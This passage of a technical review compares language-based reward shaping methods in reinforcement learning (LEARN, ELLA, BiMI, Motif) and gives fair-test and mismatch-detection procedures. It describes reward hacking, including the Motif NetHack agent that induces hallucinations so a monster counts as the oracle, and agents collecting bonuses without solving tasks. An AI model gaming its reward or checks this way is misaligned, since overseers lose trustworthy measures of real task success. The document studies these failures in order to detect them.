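An agent given a fixed reward for every message did worse than one with no bonus at all, because it kept repeating easy events such as walking into the nearest wall. Mu and colleagues treat this agent as a stand-in for LEARN and ELLA, which seems unfair to ELLA because it rewards each subtask only once per episode. L-NovelD's message bonus without the state bonus is a closer match to ELLA, since it also counts each message once per episode. It did worse than the full L-NovelD throughout, so the messages worked best when combined with a bonus for moving around.

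**Messages as an input.** In the main experiment, all the MiniHack agents received the messages as input to their policies, but the MiniGrid agents did not. When Mu and colleagues gave the messages to every MiniGrid agent, so that all had the same information, the overall gains fell by about half, from 47% to 23% for AMIGo and from 85% to 46% for NovelD. On the MiniGrid tasks, AMIGo and L-AMIGo reached nearly the same final scores, 0.88 and 0.90, although L-AMIGo still learned faster or more reliably.

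One comparison replaced each message with a number, so "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The numbers still identified each event, but no longer showed that two events both involved doors. L-NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words, while L-AMIGo did better with words, by 0.20 or 32%.

Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly by grouping many states under one description, and that the meaning of the words matters less. This fits their results for L-NovelD, but their results for L-AMIGo seem to contradict it. If the comparison covers the same tasks, the version of L-AMIGo that used numbers instead of words scored about 0.64, only 0.07 above AMIGo, and the words added another 0.20. The network learned these words from scratch, so they carried no general knowledge and could help only when messages shared a word, such as "door".

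The L-NovelD result suggests that if the environment already reports events under fixed codes, a bonus based on those codes may work as well as one based on sentences. The experiments also provide little evidence about grounding errors, because the environment supplied every message and none were false.

### ELLA and RIDE

Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with RIDE, which learns a compact representation of the state and gives each action a bonus proportional to how much the action changes that representation.

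On Sequence-Maze, the task with two instructions in a fixed order, ELLA and RIDE each improved sample efficiency, and adding their rewards together improved it further. The combination was not significantly better than either reward alone on Unlock-Maze, where the agent needs a key of the right colour, or on one-room Put Next. The plots show a spread over three seeds for most methods but not for RIDE alone, so its curves may come from single runs, which makes it hard to say whether ELLA or RIDE is better.

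The two rewards may complement each other, because RIDE encourages the agent to open doors and move objects while ELLA directs it to the objects in the instruction. But Mirchandani and colleagues had to find the weights by trial and error, since ELLA's limit on λ assumes no other frequent rewards. A poor balance can sharply reduce success. When Wang and colleagues simply added an RND bonus to their one-shot reward code, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 58.3% to 0.1%.

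### Montezuma's Revenge without language

After Kaplan and colleagues published their command list in 2017, methods that use no language, and so need nobody to describe the route, made large progress on the full game of Montezuma's Revenge. One was RND, used directly as an exploration bonus. Another was Go-Explore, which archives the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further.

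LEARN's results aren't comparable to these, because its tasks were only short stretches of the game. Climbing down one ladder more often doesn't show that an agent could get through the pyramid. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test a bonus without language on those tasks, so the paper doesn't show whether RND would have saved as many steps. An agent that explores the whole game well is not necessarily quick at one short task, where a hint about which way to go may be more useful.

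### Counting the whole cost

LEARN saved about 141,500 steps per run, and the network behind its reward needed 6,870 descriptions. If someone collects them for a single task, each description saves about 21 steps. The descriptions can serve other tasks in the same game, so the balance improves with reuse:

| Tasks, with one training run each | Steps saved per description |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 15 | 309 |
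| 100 | 2,060 |
| 1,000 | 20,600 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a step costs. Suppose a description takes one minute to write, and a minute of writing costs as much as a minute of running the environment. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second completes 60,000 steps in that minute, so the descriptions break even only after about 2,900 tasks. A physical robot that takes five steps per second completes 300, so they break even after 15 tasks. People's time usually costs more than a simulator's, so the simulator would need even more tasks to break even. The robot estimate is optimistic because LEARN can't handle a robot arm's continuous actions.

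The method took more work than collecting 6,870 descriptions. Goyal and colleagues had three people describe each of 2,708 clips, which makes about 8,100 descriptions, and discarded the bad ones. They also needed training runs to choose the text encoder and λ. For each setting, they trained on 14 tasks with three descriptions each, at 500,000 steps per run. That is 21 million steps per setting, as many as the language saved on about 150 tasks. They compared three encoders, so they had to try at least three settings. Builders can avoid these runs by adopting the final setting, though they may need to repeat them for a new game.

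In general, the number of tasks needed to break even is

one-time cost / (saving per task − repeated cost per task)

with everything in the same unit, such as dollars or hours. If the repeated cost exceeds the saving, no amount of reuse helps.

ELLA needs 15,000 labelled examples per type of subtask, collected once, but 2,000 worked just as well in Mirchandani and colleagues' tests on Open-and-Pick. With 500, the agent learned less well. With 100, the termination classifier was right only 66% of the time and learning broke down. At five seconds per label, a person would take less than three hours to label 2,000 examples. The examples of "go to" subtasks in two rooms served four of the six tasks, so 2,000 labels come to 500 per task. However, ELLA saved no exploration on one of those four tasks and very little on another, so dividing by all four understates the number of labels per task that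 benefits.

When a language model writes the reward code, each request costs only about two cents. The trial runs cost far more because they take up to 1,500 episodes, and Wang and colleagues leave them out of their plot of episodes needed to reach 80% success. Suppose an agent with revised code reaches 80% after 1,000 episodes and one with hand-made shaping after 2,000. With 1,500 episodes of trial runs included, the revised code takes 2,500 episodes, which is more than the hand-made shaping. If ten agents are trained with the same function, the trial runs add only 150 episodes to each. A person who writes a reward by hand usually needs trial runs too, and papers rarely count those either.

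Most of the work of comparing images in Müller and Kudenko's method has to be repeated for each run, because each run learns its own potential function from new labels. Later runs can reduce this work only if the builder keeps the finished potential function and reuses it.

### A minimal fair test

A fair test needs four agents besides the one with the language-based reward:

| Comparison agent | What the comparison shows |
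|---|---|
| No shaping | Whether the reward helps at all |
| A bonus without language, such as RND | Whether the text is better than general exploration |
| Hand-made shaping | How close the text comes to a reward by someone who knows the task |
| The same reward program with shuffled or irrelevant text | Whether the content of the text matters |

Researchers most often leave out the last comparison, with irrelevant text, even though Müller and Kudenko's agents eventually beat unshaped ones with labels that were always wrong. The irrelevant text should produce about as much reward as the real text. In Door Key, "pick up the ball" would never produce any reward because there is no ball, so the agent would train without shaping. "Go to the top left corner, then go to the bottom left corner" would be a better choice. If the environment supplies event codes, the test by Mu and colleagues with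 numbers in place of messages is also worth repeating.

All five agents should receive the same inputs, including the text, and the builder should tune each one with equal effort. RND solved the 5×5 Door Key grid completely with a well-chosen weight, but reached only 13% success with the weight that Wang and colleagues used first. Hand-made shaping needs the same care, since a careless version makes any language-based reward look good by comparison.

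The budget should count all environment steps, including those used for trial runs, recordings and the search for λ. The experiments by Wang and colleagues nearly meet all these conditions, but they don't include an agent given irrelevant text.

Three seeds are too few when runs either succeed or fail. Even if all three runs succeed with language and all three fail without it, a two-sided exact test gives p = 0.10. With five runs each, the same split gives p = 0.008. With ten runs each, the test can also detect a partial difference, such as ten successes against five (p = 0.03). If a language model writes the reward function, each seed should get a newly written one, because ten runs with one function can't show how often the model writes a bad one.

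## Detecting a mismatch between the language and the task

An agent may do worse with a language-based reward than without it because the reward model misinterpreted a good text or because the text doesn't suit the task. Comparing the agent's performance with and without the reward doesn't reveal which problem occurred. Retraining the reward model won't help if the text is at fault, so a builder needs to know the signs of each problem.

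### Four kinds of mismatch in Door Key

The examples here use invented numbers. The agent has 100 steps, the shortest solution takes 16 of them, and we ignore discounting, so the fastest success earns a reward of 0.856.

A program can implement a correct text wrongly. Suppose the text is "open the door" and the agent is meant to get 0.05 for every step it faces an open door. MiniGrid stores an open door as 0, a closed one as 1 and a locked one as 2. If the programmer mixes up 0 and 2, the agent gets the reward for facing the locked door instead. Over ninety steps it collects 4.5, far more than it would get for reaching the goal, and it would stop getting this reward if it unlocked the door.

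A text can leave out a necessary step. When the text is "go to the door, then go to the green square" and the agent gets a single bonus of 0.05 for each step of the text, it learns to walk to the locked door. Nothing then rewards it for going back to get the key, so it makes progress only if it picks up the key by chance.

A text can also describe a poor route, like the narration that made the agent fetch a key for an unlocked door. Suppose the text begins with "go to the top left corner", which adds 20 steps to the solution. If the bonus for visiting the corner is 0.2 and the detour reduces the task reward by only 0.18, the agent takes the detour and solves the task every time, but slowly.

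Finally, the text may describe something that the task doesn't reward. Suppose the text is "stay in the room with the key" and each step there earns 0.01. An agent that stays until time runs out collects 1.00, while one that leaves after 12 steps and reaches the goal after 16 collects 0.12 + 0.856 = 0.976, so the agent learns to stay.

| Mismatch | Language-based reward during training | Success during training | What remains of the harm with a potential |
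|---|---|---|---|
| Misread text | rises early and stays high | stays near 0 | slower learning, because unlocking the door lowers the potential |
| Incomplete text | rises to one bonus and stops | stays near 0 until the agent finds the key by chance | the text still gives no help with the key |
| Poor route | reaches its maximum | near 100%, but episodes take 36 steps instead of 16 | detours early in training |
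| Unrewarded behaviour | reaches its maximum | stays near 0 or falls back to it | slower learning, because leaving the room lowers the potential |

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in all four cases, so the only harm is slower learning. That can still matter, as it did on task 14 of the LEARN experiments, where language slowed the agent down. If the builder does want the agent to stay in the room, that requirement belongs in the task reward, because an agent given the instruction only through a potential will learn to ignore it.

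The curves look almost the same whether the text is misread or describes behaviour that the task doesn't reward. Only recordings of the episodes can distinguish the two cases, by showing whether the agent did what the text describes.

### High scores for failed instructions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied misreading in reward models based on cosine similarity. Such a model represents the behaviour and the instruction as vectors, and gives a higher reward the more closely their directions match. They studied two of these models, both of which use CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. One is a version of PixL2R that uses only the latest frame. The other, ELLM-, compares the instruction with changes over several frames.

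They tested the models in three environments:

- Montezuma's Revenge, with 97 hand-written instructions.
- Crafter, with a fixed list of instructions that leads to mining a diamond.
- A MiniGrid task with nine rooms, in which the agent has to touch at least three objects in the right order.

Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and played the frames backwards or negated the instruction ("do not climb down the ladder"). They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the two halves of either the recording or the instruction, or cut one half off. In Door Key, cutting off half the recording would be like scoring an agent that only picks up the key against "pick up the key, then open the door".

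The models gave high scores to these manipulated pairs in all three environments, although Huang and colleagues had included similar pairs as negative examples in training. One variant is a poor test, however, because an agent recorded completing both steps has fulfilled a shortened instruction that mentions only the first, and should receive a high score.

These errors also affect which instruction comes next. In the original versions of both models, the program moves on once the rewards for the current instruction add up to 2.0. An agent that gets 0.2 per step for behaviour roughly similar to the instruction therefore reaches the next instruction after 10 steps, without completing the current one.

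The problems in training were hard to predict from accuracy on recorded data. When the CLIP models accepted a pair from the test data, they were right 98% of the time in Crafter, 83% to 88% in Montezuma's Revenge and 70% to 73% in MiniGrid. But those recordings came from experts. In Montezuma's Revenge, exploring agents received rewards across large parts of the rooms, even for falling off cliffs.

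### Worse than a novelty bonus

Huang and colleagues then trained PPO agents with these rewards and compared them with DEIR, a bonus for unfamiliar observations. The score combines the success rates on the subtasks, and higher is better. In Montezuma's Revenge and MiniGrid, the subtasks are the instructions, which should favour the agents trained with language rewards.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
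|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Neither language-based reward beat plain PPO in any environment, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small. In MiniGrid, adding PixL2R to DEIR cut the score by more than two-thirds.

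The loss in Crafter probably has more to do with incomplete instructions than with misreading, since the models were most accurate there. Huang and colleagues note that their fixed instructions don't cover what to do when zombies attack. An agent that follows them step by step may do worse than one that learns to survive, and a more accurate reward model wouldn't fix this.

### False positives against missed rewards

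To compare missed rewards with false ones, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned model with a program that had access to the game's internal state. One version left out a percentage of the correct rewards. Another gave every correct reward, plus a single false reward of 0.1 at each location in the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because 10% of a map can contain many more locations than 10% of a list of subgoals.

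A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

| Agent | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 0% |
| PPO with perfect language-based reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO with RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO with RND and perfect language-based reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| The same, but being near a subgoal also earns a small reward | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| The same, but subgoals count in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

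The agent trained with PPO and RND alone received no language-based rewards, which is equivalent to missing every one, and it did far better than the two agents with false positives. This is the paper's best evidence that giving a false reward can be worse than giving no reward.

When order didn't matter, the agent kept trying to complete the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key it needed. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the maximum total reward, but the agent rarely found a policy that did this. Preserving the optimal policy would not by itself have solved this problem.

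The experiment also shows the effect of instructions that describe a poor route. With RND alone, the agent found that it could jump straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. It learned faster than the agent given only the perfect language-based reward. The two rewards combined gave the highest average, but their lead over RND alone (0.608 ± 0.073 against 0.550 ± 0.066) is too small to show that the instructions helped.

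Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that overestimating how close the agent is to success can increase an upper bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one. However, underestimating also increases one part of that bound, and they derive no explicit limit for the overestimates. The argument may explain the results, but it doesn't prove that false positives are always worse.

### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

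BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) is their remedy. It gives a reward for an instruction only once, and only if the similarity score reaches a high threshold. The reward is

r = max(1[p(l|τ) ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0)

where p(l|τ) is the similarity between the instruction l and the agent's recent behaviour τ, and q̂ is the threshold. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, p(l), is the share of steps on which the model accepted this instruction during the previous round of training.

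Suppose the model accepted "climb down the ladder" on 30% of all steps and "jump to grab the key" on 2%. The agent then gets a reward of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for the ladder and 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for the key. The subtraction comes from mutual information, which measures how much information one thing gives about another. If the model accepts an instruction almost regardless of what the agent does, its acceptance gives little information about the agent's behavior.

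The builder sets the threshold q̂ from the scores of pairs known to match, to accept at least 90% of them. The published pseudocode uses the 90th percentile of those scores, which would accept only about 10%. That doesn't fit the reported results, in which the CLIP models accepted about 95% to 98% of the matching test pairs. Anyone implementing BiMI should use the 10th percentile to accept 90%, or a higher threshold if false positives are the bigger worry.

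| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR, for comparison | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R, binary reward only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, binary reward only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

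Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for PixL2R and 22% for ELLM-, but most of the gain comes from MiniGrid, where BiMI tripled PixL2R's score. In Crafter, subtracting p(l) made the results worse. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction reduces the reward for frequent behaviour even when it is necessary.

DEIR alone, a novelty bonus, is a harder baseline, and BiMI alone did worse than it in every environment. Combining the two clearly beat DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, roughly matched it in MiniGrid and did much worse in Crafter. So BiMI makes a noisy reward less harmful, but only the Montezuma's Revenge result is evidence that the language then adds much to a novelty bonus.

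Training was also short, at one million frames for MiniGrid and Crafter and eight million for Montezuma's Revenge, which no agent solved. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were especially hard and may exaggerate the effect of false positives. On easier tasks, a reward for partial success could help more than it hurts.

### Later evidence on false positives

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *MARVL* that BiMI hasn't effectively solved the false positive problem, but they don't compare their method with BiMI, so this is a criticism rather than a failed replication.

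Their analysis shows another cause of misreading. When they used CLIP to convert images from five robot tasks into lists of numbers, the images formed groups by camera angle instead of by task. Changing the camera angle could therefore affect the reward more than progress on the task does.

Zhou and colleagues also set their threshold differently from BiMI, which uses examples of success. Their method records the scores during the agent's first 10,000 steps and treats a chosen percentile as background noise. It then suppresses scores below this level and amplifies those above it. This threshold needs no matching pairs and covers the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent, which expert recordings leave out. But it won't account for any false positives the agent finds later.

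Newer models still make such mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top score of 5 to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down on the towel. It also gave only a 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut assembly task using only a vision-language model's judgments. The agent collected high rewards but never completed the task.

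A stricter threshold seems to help newer models too. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small vision-language model too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced the false positives. The check used only 40 hand-labelled recordings and didn't measure the effect of BiMI's other parts.

### Motif: a loophole in the task reward

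The mistake can also be in the task reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on NetHack, which displays short messages such as "The door opens." They derived the language-based reward from the preferences of Llama 2, a language model, between pairs of these messages. The reward for a message shrank each time the message reappeared within an episode.

In one task, the agent gets a task reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

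But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking, and the environment recorded a success if the monster happened to look like the oracle.

An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick. The language-based reward alone generally led to sensible play, such as fighting monsters and staying alive. Together, the two rewards gave the agent the skills to carry out the trick and a reason to do so. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that work acceptably on their own produce unwanted behaviour when combined.

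Potential-based shaping wouldn't close this loophole, because it preserves how the task reward ranks policies, even where that ranking is unintended. The direct fix is to change the success check. Klissarov and colleagues report that when successes during hallucinations didn't count, their method had a lower success rate but still performed well.

With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. A builder who tested only that prompt would have missed the loophole.

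### A checking procedure

A builder can look for all of these problems in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. Log the task reward and the language-based reward separately, along with the success rate and the episode length. The total can rise while success falls. With a potential, the builder should log the potential itself, because the shaping rewards cancel out over an episode.
2. Inspect the failed episodes with the highest language-based reward, and check at each bonus whether the agent did what the text describes. If it didn't, the program misread the text. If it did, the text is probably incomplete or describes something the task doesn't reward. The builder should also watch some successes, since the Motif agent's trick would never appear among the failures.
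3. Swap in a wrong instruction. The quickest version scores existing recordings against a negated text, or against the right steps in the wrong order. If the scores barely change, the program is ignoring part of the text. The builder can then train an agent with the wrong text to find out how much damage it does.
4. Remove the bonus and retrain. If the trained agent continues without the bonus and its solutions get shorter, the text was probably recommending a detour. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep taking the detour anyway, so the builder should also train a new agent without the bonus and compare the two.

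Checking high-bonus failures helps find the worst errors, but estimating how common errors are requires a random sample of bonuses. If all 20 bonuses in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For a sample of 60 with no errors, the limit falls to about 5%.

If an agent trained with a shaping potential settles on following the wrong text in step 3, the builder should check that the potential is zero at the end of every episode.

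### Automatic alarms and their mistakes

Wang and colleagues automated part of this inspection. After each trial run, a program applied two main rules and sent any warnings to the language model that was revising the reward code:

- If the average total reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting bonuses without solving the task.
- If the average total reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the bonuses may be too weak.

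The first rule detects agents like the one that walked in circles for 0.02 per forward move. It can also raise a false alarm when the reward is working. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for getting the key and 0.5 for opening the door, and it gets the key in 80% of episodes and opens the door in 40%. Its bonuses average 0.6 per episode. If it reaches the goal in only 10% of episodes, the rule raises an alarm, although the agent may just need more training.

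The rule also misses many problems. For example, it never flags an agent that takes a detour but always succeeds, or one that gets a single false bonus of 0.05 per episode.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules by removing them one at a time and repeating the whole process with three seeds. A third rule, for stalled learning, needs more than 1,000 trial episodes, so it could not trigger in these 500-episode runs.

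| Task | All rules | Without the high-reward alarm | Without the weak-bonus alarm | Without the stalled-learning alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Removing the high-reward alarm raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that false alarms had led the language model to revise rewards that were already working. That is plausible, but the test is noisy. As the last column shows, removing a rule that never triggered lowered success on the same task from 71% to 18%, a larger change that must be due to chance.

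Wang and colleagues got a different result in another test, which varied the reward level that triggers the alarm and used up to five seeds per setting. On KeyCorridor, success averaged 74% with a level of 0.3, 53% with 0.5 and 48% with 1.0. The most sensitive setting did best, although it should have done worst if false alarms were the main problem. The spread between seeds was about 40 to 48 points, so neither test settles whether the alarm helps or hurts on this task.

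The false alarms in two simulated running and hopping tasks are much clearer. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The alarm went off after every trial run, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares the first and second halves of a trial run. The new rule gives a warning if the average reward falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the agents. On the hopping task, the agents averaged 472 with the new rule and 525 with the old one. Training without any shaping for 1,600 episodes reached 882.

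Longer trial runs may help in tasks with a clear definition of success, because an agent that has had more time to learn is less likely to look as if it is exploiting the bonuses. On KeyCorridor, all three seeds reached 100% with 800 trial episodes, while the average was 40% with 500. Three seeds are too few to establish the size of the effect.

Once there are some failed and some successful episodes, a builder can also compare the language-based reward in each. If the reward is higher in failed episodes, the agent may be gaining reward by avoiding the goal, regardless of the size of the bonuses. If any of these signals appears, watching a few recordings before changing the reward is safer than letting a program revise it automatically.
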